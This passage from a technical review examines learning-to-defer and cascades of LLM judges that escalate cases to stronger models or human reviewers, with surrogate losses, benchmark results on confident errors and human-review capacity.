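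The two parts also depend on each other, since the classifier should keep the cases it is good at and be good at the cases it keeps. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that this makes the problem hard even when both parts are linear, meaning that each separates the cases with a single flat boundary. Even if a pair with no errors exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate clearly below 50%, unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. Without deferral, an error-free linear classifier is easy to find if one exists.

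Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real one. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the best rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Madras and colleagues used an average of the model's loss and the human's, weighted by the probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag showed that a version for more than two labels is not consistent. In their test on photographs, a system trained with it learned never to defer, because the model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, so deferring offered no advantage during training.

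Their own surrogate treats deferral as one more label. A pass/fail judge then has three outputs, q(pass), q(fail) and q(defer), which add up to 1. The loss on one case is

surrogate = −log q(y) − 1[m = y] · log q(defer)

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label. The second rewards deferring, but only on cases that the human got right. When the loss is at its minimum, each output is proportional to the chance that the option is right. If a reply deserves a pass with probability 0.7 and the human is right with probability 0.9, the outputs for pass, fail and defer are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, each divided by their sum of 1.9, or about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. Deferral has the highest output, so the system defers, which is the best choice when there is no fee for deferring.

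Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that these probabilities can imply that the human has more than a 100% chance of being right. That chance is calculated as q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)), which gives 0.9 in the example. But q(defer) can exceed 0.5, and at 0.6 the estimated chance would be 1.5. They trained a system on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even with those estimates rounded down to 1, the expert's estimated accuracy differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

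A new surrogate fixes the fault by giving each output its own yes/no question, such as "is the correct label pass?" or "will the human be right?". The outputs no longer have to add up to 1, and each one is a valid probability. The gap fell to 3.0 points. The new surrogate is also consistent, and in tests on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions it was about as accurate as the old one or better.

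A system that picks the highest output can work well despite the fault. The estimates matter when an operator subtracts a fee from them or uses them to predict how many errors the reviewers will make. With calibrated estimates, the operator can also change the fee later without retraining, although the classifier will still specialise in the cases it was trained to keep.

### What the experiments found

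Madras and colleagues tested whether a model can make good use of a human who is less accurate than the model overall. One of their datasets, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. A second neural network simulated the human. Its inputs also included whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, but the researchers flipped its predictions for defendants below the mean age with 30% probability.

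At every deferral rate, the system that learned to defer was more accurate than one with an ordinary reject option. The best versions also beat both the model and the simulated human working alone. They deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the simulated human was reliable. Two thresholds on the model's score could not have produced this pattern, because a young and an old defendant can have the same score.

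Mozannar and Sontag tested the capacity argument. In each of 200 trials, they generated 1,000 training cases in two groups, with a simulated expert who did as well as possible on one group. Both the classifier and the rejector were linear. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 9.1. It did about as well as a system that was given each case's group during training.

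This gain required a change to the surrogate. Mozannar and Sontag multiplied the first term by a weight α on the cases that the expert got right. The surrogate is consistent only when α is 1, but the gain appeared when α was 0 and the classifier learned nothing from those cases. With α at 0.5 or 1, joint training only matched separate training, because the classifier was still trained to fit every case. In the worked example, a judge trained with α at 0 would learn its verdicts only from the 20 medical replies and 200 pieces of code that the doctor gets wrong.

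The consistency proof gives little support to the main argument for joint training, because the proof assumes a model that can fit anything, and such a model does not need to specialise.

Joint training can also help when training data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag trained both kinds of system on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. The joint system was right on 70.1% of test images, compared with 62.3% for the separate one. They attribute the gap to the separate approach's need to train two networks, one to predict the label and one to predict the expert's errors. With the full training set, the joint system's advantage was about one percentage point, averaged over experts of different strengths.

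Another test used real human answers from CIFAR10H, a dataset with about fifty crowdworker labels for each image. The researchers drew one answer per image at random to represent an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time.

| System | Right overall | Share deferred | Model right on the cases it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 96.3% | 48% | 99.2% |
| Trained separately | 95.1% | 21% | 96.1% |

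Only the joint system was more accurate than the annotator alone, but it also deferred more than twice as many images as the separate system. It needed about 23 extra reviews for each extra correct answer, so it would be the better choice only if avoiding an error were worth more than 23 reviews.

The test closest to judging chatbot replies used 24,783 tweets, which the system had to label as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Joint training helped only slightly. With one simulated annotator, it reached 92.9%, compared with 92.4% for separate training. A system that knew the annotator's exact error rates reached only 93.2%, so little improvement was possible.

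### Labels, changing experts and fees

The most practical objection is that joint training needs many human labels. Each training case needs a correct label and a separate verdict from the kind of human who will handle deferred cases. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where the correct label could come from three or more radiologists and the human verdict from another radiologist who did not help set that label. The same arrangement for 2,000 rubric verdicts would take at least 8,000 human judgments.

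One option is to collect human verdicts for only some of the cases. In the CIFAR10H test, Mozannar and Sontag had human verdicts for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict where the human would err, and used its predictions in place of the missing verdicts. Predicting errors is enough because the surrogate loss uses only whether the human was right, and it is easier than predicting the human's answer.

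*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that, on three image datasets, 50 labels per expert closed most of the gap to a system with full expert labels, provided the labels were of high quality. The experts were simulated, however, and the mistakes of people who grade replies against a rubric may be much harder to predict from so few examples.

A second objection is that the loss treats the human as fixed, while real reviewers get tired, improve with practice or leave. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the decisions of many people, since people often share tendencies. The rule would then fit the average reviewer and miss differences between individuals. Research on experts who change is recent and includes *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

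*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning while in use. It leaves a language model unchanged and uses human reviews of the cases it defers to learn how accurate the model is at each level of stated confidence. These reviews arrive late and cover only deferred cases, so a rule that wrongly stops deferring some kind of case would also stop getting the reviews that could correct it.

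A third problem is underfitting, where the classifier learns less than it has the capacity to. Including a fee in the surrogate can cause this. In Mozannar and Sontag's general formula, when the human is wrong and the fee is c, the correct label gets a weight of 1 + c and every wrong label gets a weight of c. With a fee of 0.1 and 100 labels, the wrong labels have a combined weight of 9.9, against 1.1 for the correct one. A pass/fail judge has only one wrong label, with a weight of 0.1, so the problem should be much milder there.

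### Several experts

With several reviewers, the system has to decide whether to defer a case and who should get it. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) adds one extra label for each expert and gives each expert a separate cost, which can combine errors and fees. One of the experts can be a strong model judge instead of a person, with its own fee.

As in an earlier example, suppose an error costs 10 units, a call to the strong judge costs 0.05 and a human review costs 1. Dividing by the cost of an error gives a fee of 0.005 for the strong judge and 0.1 for the human. The best choice is the one whose probability of being right, minus its fee, is highest.

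| Case | Cheap judge | Strong judge, less fee | Human, less fee | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation | 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.005 = 0.895 | 0.92 − 0.1 = 0.82 | Strong judge |
| Whether a reply is tactful | 0.60 | 0.62 − 0.005 = 0.615 | 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80 | Human |
| Whether a reply contains a comma | 0.99 | 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985 | 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88 | Cheap judge |

The second case skips the strong judge, as in early abstention. If the strong judge has low confidence about the calculation, a cascade would pass the case on to a human, but this rule doesn't, because it makes only one choice per case.

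Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts hurts accuracy when a system is trained with the usual surrogate losses, even though the system could ignore the extra experts. They trained a small image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right on 85% of pictures of five breeds and 75% of pictures of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As they added experts with different specialities, both the classifier and the whole system became less accurate.

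This happens because the outputs at the surrogate's minimum shrink as experts are added. Each label's output is its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' chances of being right. Suppose the correct label is pass with probability 0.7 and every expert is right with probability 0.8. With one expert, the outputs for pass and fail are 0.39 and 0.17. With ten experts, they are 0.08 and 0.03, so the classifier has to learn a much smaller difference from the same noisy data.

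As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose counting only one expert for each training case, the one the system currently rates highest among those who got the case right. The sum in the denominator then no longer grows with every added expert. They prove that the new surrogate is consistent and report better results with both simulated and real experts. An operator whose reviewers are very similar could avoid the problem by treating them as a single expert.

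### Leaving the judge fixed

Joint training requires access to the model's parameters. Operators usually reach a commercial judge through an API that returns its verdicts but doesn't let them retrain it with a new loss. Two-stage methods work under this restriction. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes one, based on a 2023 paper by Mao, Mohri and colleagues. The first stage trains a predictor in the ordinary way. The second leaves it fixed and trains a separate function that assigns each case to the most suitable expert. An operator with a finished judge can start at the second stage.

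*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with a single expert and no fee, the second stage is an ordinary yes/no classification problem. Deferring doesn't change the number of errors when the judge and the human are both right or both wrong, so the operator can drop those cases and train any standard classifier on the rest to predict which of the two is right.

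If the doctor and the judge trained on everything make independent errors in the worked example, exactly one of them is right on about 354 of the 1,000 replies. Of these, the doctor is right on 115 of the 130 medical replies but only 72 of the 224 pieces of code. A classifier that sees the text can easily learn to send medical replies to the doctor and keep the code, which gives the 860 right verdicts in the third row of the first table. If deferring carries a fee, the operator can't drop the replies where both are right or both are wrong from the training data, because deferring them costs money without reducing errors.

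Two-stage training loses the final 70 right verdicts in that example because the judge cannot specialise. Mozannar and Sontag expect specialisation to matter most when the model is small or has little training data. In a real cascade, a large general-purpose judge is therefore likely to lose less than a small one that the operator trains for a single rubric.

Bouchard's score trained on the gain is a second-stage rule of this kind, with a stronger model as the expert. The score did not always beat plain confidence, so an operator should compare any learned rule with a simple threshold before paying for the labels the rule needs.

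### Preference labels and language model judges

Some methods already combine human and automatic labels for the preference pairs used to train reward models. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) uses a learned router to send each pair to either people or a language model. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label the pairs first, then repeatedly trains a reward model while people annotate selected pairs. These methods choose the pairs where human labels are most useful for training another model, which may not be the cases where a human verdict would most improve the accuracy of a final grade.

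*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of producing preference labels by how often they agree with trusted human labels. People working without language model tools agreed with 81% of the labels in one group of pairs and 76% in another. Combining a language model's labels with human curation raised this to 87% and 77%, and retrieving relevant samples for each pair raised it to 93% and 84%. The people and the model work together, and no rule assigns each pair to one or the other. The tools still affect the deferral loss, because a reviewer makes different errors with good tools than without them, so a deferral rule trained on one case would be wrong for the other.

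Published examples of learned deferral from language model judges to human reviewers are hard to find. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites the papers by Madras and colleagues and by Mozannar and Sontag, but its subject is panels of automatic judges. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which routes annotation tasks in online retail, comes closer. It treats human review as both a way to settle a case and a source of new labels. A review can therefore be worth more than the single error it might prevent, particularly when a task is new and has few labels. The deferral loss above leaves out this benefit, so a model trained with it would send too few cases to people early in a project.

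## When the cheap judge is confidently wrong

Confident errors are wrong verdicts with a confidence at or above the threshold. The cascade accepts them, so no later judge or reviewer sees them. They look the same as correct verdicts in the results, so people can find them only by checking accepted verdicts.

### Inaccuracy, overconfidence and confident errors

A judge can be inaccurate and still make few confident errors. Suppose one judge gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong but has a confidence of 0.9 or higher on only 300 cases, of which 3 are wrong. A second judge gets only 50 cases wrong but has a confidence of 0.9 or higher on all 1,000. At a threshold of 0.9, the first judge makes 3 confident errors and the second makes 50, but the first escalates 700 cases and the second escalates none.

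Poor calibration is a separate problem from confident errors. Even a perfectly calibrated judge gets 5 of every 100 verdicts wrong when its confidence is 0.95, and with a threshold of 0.9, all 5 are confident errors. An overconfident judge can still be less confident, on average, in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones.

On HaluEval, for example, GPT-6 Astra's confidence was 0.9 or higher on 2,883 of the 3,000 answers, which included 85% of its errors. Jev's confidence was that high on 2,491 answers, which included 45% of its errors. Yet Li and colleagues measured almost the same AUROC for both, 0.831 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.827 for Jev. GPT-6 Astra's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors about as well as Jev's does, but most of the useful differences are between scores above 0.9, and a threshold of 0.9 treats all of those scores the same.

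### How common they are

A judge's confident errors can be measured as a share of the verdicts that the cascade accepts or as a share of all the judge's errors.

At a threshold of 0.9 on Jev's confidence, averaged over both orders of the replies, 20 of 1,130 accepted verdicts on RewardBench were wrong (1.8%), as were 7 of 123 on JudgeBench (5.7%). These were 19% and 11% of Jev's errors on the two benchmarks, and the threshold escalated the rest. With only seven errors, the true JudgeBench rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. In the later test on two new sets of difficult pairs, 15 of 229 verdicts at this level of confidence were wrong (6.6%).

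The next table compares judges on single calls, with each pair shown in one order only. It counts verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

| Judge | Price per 1,000 judgments | RewardBench: wrong | Share of its errors | JudgeBench: wrong | Share of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.044 | 24 of 1,155 (2.1%) | 21% | 9 of 138 (6.5%) | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 23 of 581 (4.0%) | 14% | 4 of 28 (14.3%) | 3% |
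| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 83 of 1,379 (6.0%) | 70% | 55 of 292 (18.8%) | 65% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | $3.17–8.47 | 11 of 986 (1.1%) | 6% | 2 of 160 (1.2%) | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.04 | 46 of 1,404 (3.3%) | 53% | 30 of 297 (10.1%) | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 46 of 1,306 (3.5%) | 41% | 6 of 299 (2.0%) | 25% |

A more expensive judge's confident verdicts are not necessarily wrong less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs more than a hundred times as much as Jev and is more accurate on both benchmarks, but its confident verdicts are wrong more often on both. GPT-6 Astra's confident verdicts are wrong more often than Jev's on RewardBench and less often on JudgeBench. Qwen3.6 has the best record in the table and costs at least 70 times as much as Jev.

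An operator needs both figures to compare judges. GPT-4.1 mini made only 3% of its JudgeBench errors with high confidence, but it had high confidence on just 28 of 350 pairs and got 4 of those wrong.

On HaluEval, 6.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong according to the benchmark's labels. The real rate is probably much lower. The researchers checked a sample by hand, and only 10 of Jev's 30 errors in it remained after they corrected the labels.

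### When the wrong reply is better presented

Jev's confidence is a much weaker guide to whether it is right when the worse reply is the more elaborate one. Li and colleagues tested this with RM-Bench, a benchmark that has each good and bad reply in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. For each of 500 prompts, they compared every style of the good reply with every style of the bad one, in both orders. The table groups the pairs by which reply was more elaborate.

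| More elaborate reply | Pairs | Wrong at 0.9 or higher | Wrong at 0.99 or higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 1,500 | 14 of 909 (1.5%) | 2 of 474 (0.4%) | 0.870 |
| Neither | 1,500 | 25 of 839 (3.0%) | 5 of 454 (1.1%) | 0.839 |
| The worse one | 1,500 | 57 of 720 (7.9%) | 5 of 354 (1.4%) | 0.764 |

When the worse reply was more elaborate, Jev got 26 of the 151 verdicts between 0.9 and 0.95 wrong (17%). GPT-6 Astra was much less sensitive to style. In single calls, 3.9% of its confident verdicts were wrong when the better reply was more elaborate, and 4.9% were wrong when the worse reply was. The corresponding rates for Jev were 1.8% and 10.0%.

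A preference for long replies does not explain this. When the two replies in a JudgeBench pair differed in length, Jev chose the longer one 46% of the time, although the longer one was better in 50% of them. The effect of style also varied by subject. When the wrong reply was more elaborate, Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra by 23.4 points on mathematics and 21.8 on code, but by only 0.3 on harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. Style may matter more when the judge can't work out the answer, although Jev also trailed by 9.1 points on ordinary chat.

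Some confident errors have nothing obvious to do with style. One JudgeBench problem asks how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed. With mass m = 80 and drag coefficient k = 0.27, the distance is

h = −m · ln(1 − 0.95²) / (2k) ≈ 345 metres

In one JudgeBench pair, one reply chose the correct answer, 345 metres, after a flawed derivation, and the other ended at 270. Jev chose the wrong reply with a confidence of 0.91, while GPT-6 Astra chose the right one with 0.94. Jev might have been marking the derivation instead of the answer, so the researchers reran all the JudgeBench pairs with an instruction to prioritise the correctness of the final answer. This did not change Jev's accuracy, which stayed at 79.6% over both orders of the replies. In another case, the user asked for one more line of a poem, and Jev chose a six-line continuation with a confidence of 0.97.

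### When confidence carries no information

Judges did worst when they had to check prose without a reference. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 chatbot replies, half of which human annotators had marked as containing false or invented facts. The judges saw only the user's question and the reply.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.5% | 0.91 | 0.498 |
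| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 | 0.510 |

Guessing would give 50%. With an AUROC near 0.5, verdicts above any confidence threshold are about as unreliable as those below it, and escalating from Jev to GPT-5.4 would hardly help. On summaries that the judges could check against the source document, all three agreed with 69–70% of the labels, and Jev's AUROC was 0.689. The two samples also differ in other ways, which may explain some of the improvement.

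Older judges had the same weakness on easier material. Jung and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's raw confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating its right verdicts on chatbot replies from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.457). Its confidence was also far too high. The model agreed with people on 61.8% of the cases, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.374, which implies an average confidence of about 0.99. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number raised the AUROC only to 0.490.

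### Choosing one reply from many

A low rate of confident errors can still cause trouble when a developer has a model write many replies to one prompt and keeps a reply that the judge approves. Suppose 2% of all candidate replies are wrong but get a confident pass. The chance that a set of 16 candidates contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^16 = 28%

With 64 candidates, the chance is 73%. To keep it below 5% with 16 candidates, the developer would need a judge that confidently passes a wrong reply only about 0.3% of the time.

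This calculation treats the candidates as independent. Replies that one model writes to the same prompt often share flaws, which would concentrate the confident errors on fewer prompts. Fewer than 28% of the sets would then contain a confident error, and those that did would often contain several.

The risk of keeping a wrong reply also depends on how many of the candidates are right. Assume that the judge passes every right candidate, that it also confidently passes wrong ones amounting to 2% of all candidates, and that the developer picks at random among those that pass. On an easy task where 60% of candidates are right, 62% pass and one in 31 of these is wrong. On a hard task where 1% are right, 3% pass and two-thirds of these are wrong. With 16 candidates per prompt on the hard task, the developer keeps a wrong reply for 26% of the prompts, a right one for 13%, and none for the rest.

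There is little evidence from real selection tasks. On 100 prompts with one good reply and three bad ones, Jev had a confidence of 0.9 or higher on 29 and chose a bad reply on 3 of them, or 10%. GPT-6 Astra was that confident on 62 and chose a bad reply on 5 of them, or 8%. Both rates are higher than on RewardBench pairs, but the prompts were different and the counts are small. Training on selected replies could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for passing may learn whatever style the judge confidently passes.

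### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong reply is more elaborate, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts confident errors from 57 to 5 and increases the escalation rate from 52% to 76%. A cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra is 89.1% accurate at the 0.9 threshold and 90.1% accurate at 0.99, which matches GPT-6 Astra alone.

At 0.9, the cheap judge's 57 confident errors are 3.8% of the 1,500 pairs, but the cascade is only one point, or 15 pairs, less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. This implies that GPT-6 Astra gets about 42 of the accepted pairs wrong, so escalating all the accepted pairs would correct a net 15.

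A stricter threshold can also reduce accuracy. On RewardBench, where the two judges are about equally accurate, the cascade was right on 94.2% of pairs at a threshold of 0.8 and 93.1% at 0.99. Its cost rose from 17% to 55% of the price of using GPT-6 Astra alone.

A confidence threshold cannot separate correct verdicts from wrong ones when both have the same confidence. Jev gave 2,332 verdicts with a confidence of exactly 1, and about 51 of them were wrong according to the labels. Escalating these to GPT-6 Astra would hardly have helped, because the two models were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332.

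A strict threshold also saves little when the judge's confidence is a poor predictor of its errors. On the 80 pairs that test explicit formatting instructions, Jev's AUROC was 0.57, and a threshold of 0.95 escalated 86% of the pairs. The cascade still got one more pair wrong than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

### Judging in both orders

A judge that compares two replies may change its verdict when they swap places. To guard against this, the operator can run the judge once in each order and average the probabilities. Let p(A, B) be the probability that the judge gives to the first reply when A comes first. The averaged probability that A is better is

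½ · [p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A)]

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.97 when A comes first, and gives B 0.95 when B comes first. Either verdict alone would pass a threshold of 0.9. A's average over the two orders is ½ · (0.97 + 0.05) = 0.51, so the case escalates.

How much this helps depends on whether the judge changes its verdict while confident. Li and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in all 1,850 preference pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench and counted the changed verdicts. In the table, a change counts as confident if the judge's confidence in the original order was at least 0.9.

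| Judge | Changed verdicts | Confident changes | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95 | 3 | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 0 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 40 | 0.817 | 0.905 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152 | 98 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 187 | 131 | 0.692 | 0.833 |

For the last three judges, averaging turns many confident errors into doubtful cases that the cascade can escalate. Averaging helps Jev little, because a threshold of 0.9 already escalates nearly every pair on which Jev changes its verdict. On RewardBench, Jev made 24 confident errors with one order and 20 with both. A second call to Jev is cheap enough that it may still be worthwhile, but a second call to Gemini 3.1 Pro would add about $5 per 1,000 judgments.

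Averaging over both orders can't correct an error that the judge makes in both. An elaborate wrong reply is just as elaborate when it appears second, and averaging lowered Jev's confident error rate on such pairs only from 10.0% to 7.9%. Averaging also can't be used for a pass/fail verdict on a single reply, because there is no order to reverse. Repeating the same request is no substitute, since Jev changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests. Rewording the rubric changed 4 of 48 verdicts.

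### Escalating by type of task or reply

Sending mathematics, code and logic puzzles straight to the strong judge avoids the confident errors that Jev, the cheap judge, makes on them. In the test on new workloads, the 0.99 confidence threshold escalated all 19 competition-style programming pairs, so calling Jev on them first gained nothing. The stronger judges did no better than Jev on factual prose without a reference, so the operator would need to send those cases to people or give the judge a source to check against.

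Escalating comparisons by task category misses errors that depend on the replies being compared. Jev is about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra on ordinary chat, so such a rule would leave chat with Jev, including the pairs where a more elaborate wrong reply misleads it. Similarly, on instruction following, Jev matched GPT-6 Astra on natural examples but trailed by 18.2 points on pairs where the wrong reply answered a similar but different instruction.

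A rule could also look at the replies. The RM-Bench counts allow a rough comparison of three such rules on the 1,629 confident verdicts about pairs whose replies differed in both quality and elaborateness. Of these verdicts, 71 were wrong.

| Cases to escalate in addition to those below 0.9 | Extra escalations | Errors caught | Escalations per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts for the more elaborate reply | 952 | 57 | 17 |
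| All verdicts below 0.99 | 801 | 64 | 13 |
| Verdicts below 0.99 for the more elaborate reply | 475 | 52 | 9 |

Style alone is a poor reason to escalate, since the more elaborate reply is often better. Combining style with a stricter threshold catches most of the errors with far fewer escalations. At GPT-6 Astra's price of about 1.2 cents, each error caught would cost around 11 cents, and GPT-6 Astra would not correct all of them. The result also depends on the benchmark's equal mix of helpful and misleading style, so an operator would need to test the rule on ordinary cases.

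### Adding a second cheap judge

Another option is to accept a confident verdict only if a second cheap judge agrees, but this catches fewer errors if the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested for this on rubric criteria by comparing Jev's most confident errors with the verdicts of three inexpensive language models. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

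A second judge of this kind would therefore have flagged only about 4% of Jev's most confident errors, while costing at least 16 times as much as Jev. Its own mistakes would also have caused it to escalate some correct verdicts.

Errors that only Jev makes are rare on the benchmarks in the Jev study too. Of Jev's roughly 570 errors, only 19 were among the 3,741 cases that at least 12 of the 13 other language models got right. A judge of a different design may not help either. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 was more accurate than Jev on RewardBench, but on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong reply was more elaborate, it was right only 70.6% of the time, compared with 76.6% for Jev. As a second judge, it would probably miss many of Jev's errors.

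## People as the last stage

When neither model is confident enough, the case goes to a person. In the example from the first section, a human review cost 20 times as much as a call to the strong judge and 2,000 times as much as a call to the small one. An operator can usually buy more model calls at the same price, but a team of reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases a day. Reviewers also take hours or days to answer. That delay is acceptable for a benchmark report, but usually not for a training run that uses verdicts as rewards. Developers often treat the human verdict as the correct answer, which hides the reviewers' errors.

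### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose the reviewers can handle 100 cases a day. The operator sorts the day's cases by the strong judge's confidence and sends people the 100 with the lowest. The threshold then depends on how many cases arrive. Let N be the number of cases, and F(t) the share of them that reach the strong judge and get a confidence below t. The threshold is the value of t for which

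N × F(t) = 100

If N doubles, F(t) has to halve, so the threshold falls although neither the judges nor the cost of an error has changed.

In an invented example, 1,000 cases arrive on a normal day, and the strong judge's confidence is below 0.8 on 100 of them. One day 2,000 cases arrive, and its confidence is below 0.8 on 200. The strong judge would get 55% of the 100 cases below 0.65 right, and 72% of the other 100. People get 90% of both groups right and review the lowest-confidence cases first. The operator has three ways to deal with the 100 excess cases.

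| Choice | Reviewed that day | Reviewed later | Settled by the strong judge | No verdict | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue them | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Lower the threshold to 0.65 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 38 |
| Leave them undecided | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The queue gives every case a verdict with the fewest errors, but here it never clears. The next day brings the usual 100 cases, which take up all the reviewers' time, so the backlog stays at 100 and every later case waits an extra day. A queue needs spare capacity on ordinary days:

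days to clear = backlog / (daily capacity − usual daily reviews)

If the usual load were 80 reviews, the busy day would bring 160 and leave a backlog of 60, which would clear in three days.

Lowering the threshold avoids the delay but adds 18 errors. If each error counts as a loss of 10 units, as in the earlier examples, the added loss is 180 units, so the queue is better only if the total loss from waiting is smaller. Leaving the cases undecided avoids 28 errors but gives up 72 correct verdicts. Accepting the strong judge's verdict results in an average loss of 2.8 units per case, so leaving a case undecided is better only if the loss from a missing verdict is smaller.

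Leaving cases undecided can also distort a comparison between two chatbots. If one writes replies that are harder to judge, more of its cases will be missing, and the rest will not be a fair sample. But an operator who has promised a level of agreement can't lower a calibrated threshold just because the day is busy, and must queue cases or leave them undecided.

Some operators can record the strong judge's verdict provisionally and replace it after a human review. This works for a benchmark score but not for a reward that has already changed a model's parameters.

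Fixed capacity also changes how much a case must gain to justify a review under the expected-gain rule. Salaried reviewers cost the same on quiet and busy days. When they have idle time, an extra review adds almost no cost, so any case that a person would judge better than the strong judge would is worth sending. On a busy day, each extra review displaces another, so a case must gain at least as much as the one it displaces. In the example, each excess case would gain 1.8 units from a review (0.18 × 10), so a case must gain at least that much to justify taking one of the 100 places.

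Reviewing the least confident cases does not always correct the most errors. If people were right on only 65% of the least confident group and 95% of the other, reviewing the least confident group would correct a net 10 errors, compared with 23 for the other group.

An operator can't rank a whole day's cases until the day is over, so one who has to pass cases on as they arrive needs a threshold based on a forecast. Even if the forecast of volume is perfect, the number of reviews will vary. With 2,000 independent cases that each have a 5% chance of needing review, more than 100 will need it on nearly half of all days. To exceed 100 on only about one day in 20, the operator should aim for an average of about 85. Real cases often arrive in related batches, so the operator needs a larger margin.

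### Separate rules for the larger model and the person

*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one rule for moving from a small model to a larger one and another for handing over to a human expert. Its models answer multiple-choice questions instead of judging replies. The figures below come from the workshop version, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025).

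The system works as follows:

1. The small model answers the question.
2. A model reads the answer and gives a probability that it is correct.
3. A statistical model fitted on 100 labelled cases turns this raw score into a range of plausible probabilities. The average of the range is the confidence, and its standard deviation is the uncertainty.
4. If the uncertainty is too high, the question goes straight to the human, as in early abstention. If only the confidence is too low, it goes to the larger model.
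5. The larger model's answer stands unless its own uncertainty is too high, in which case the human decides.

The uncertainty in this design measures how precisely the system can estimate its chance of being right, not how high that chance is. With enough calibration data, the system could estimate with little uncertainty that an answer from the larger model has a 50% chance of being right, and the case would never reach a person.

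The tests used two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA from the United States and MedMCQA from India). The main pair of models was the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The first test left out the human and measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra cost. The table shows the percentage difference between this gain and the gain from replacing the small model with the large one.

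| Model that checks the small model's answer | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −4.4 | −5.2 | −13.6 | −4.8 |
| Large | +118.3 | +38.1 | +5.6 | −3.7 |

The standard errors range from 9 to 17 points, so only the two large gains on school science are clearly different from zero. These gains depend on the large model checking every answer, which is cheap because reading an answer costs much less than writing out the reasoning for a new one. A judge cascade can't save money this way because the judge's whole task is to check the reply, and a large model that has returned a probability has already done that.

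The second test added the human stage. Fanconi and van der Schaar adjusted the thresholds during use to minimise

P(wrong answer without a handover) + 0.00001 × cost + 0.1 × P(handover)

For each question it handed over, the system received the correct answer and stored it for later updates. Across 1,000 questions per dataset, the cascade accumulated less of this combined risk on three of the four datasets than either model alone with its own handover rule. On MedQA, the advantage was unclear. The conference version adds MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reports better accuracy at lower cost than single models "in most cases".

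These results provide little evidence about real reviewers, because no people took part. The answer key supplied the answer to every question handed over, so the simulated reviewer was never wrong. A reviewer who got 10% of these cases wrong would double the average penalty for a handover from 0.1 to 0.2.

The human expert's cost was also very low, at 0.1, about the same as one answer from the large model, which has 8 billion parameters. The cost formula multiplies a model's size in billions of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words), counting each token the model writes as five. If a question and its answer each have 200 tokens, the large model costs 8 × (200 + 5 × 200) = 9,600 units, or 0.096 after weighting.

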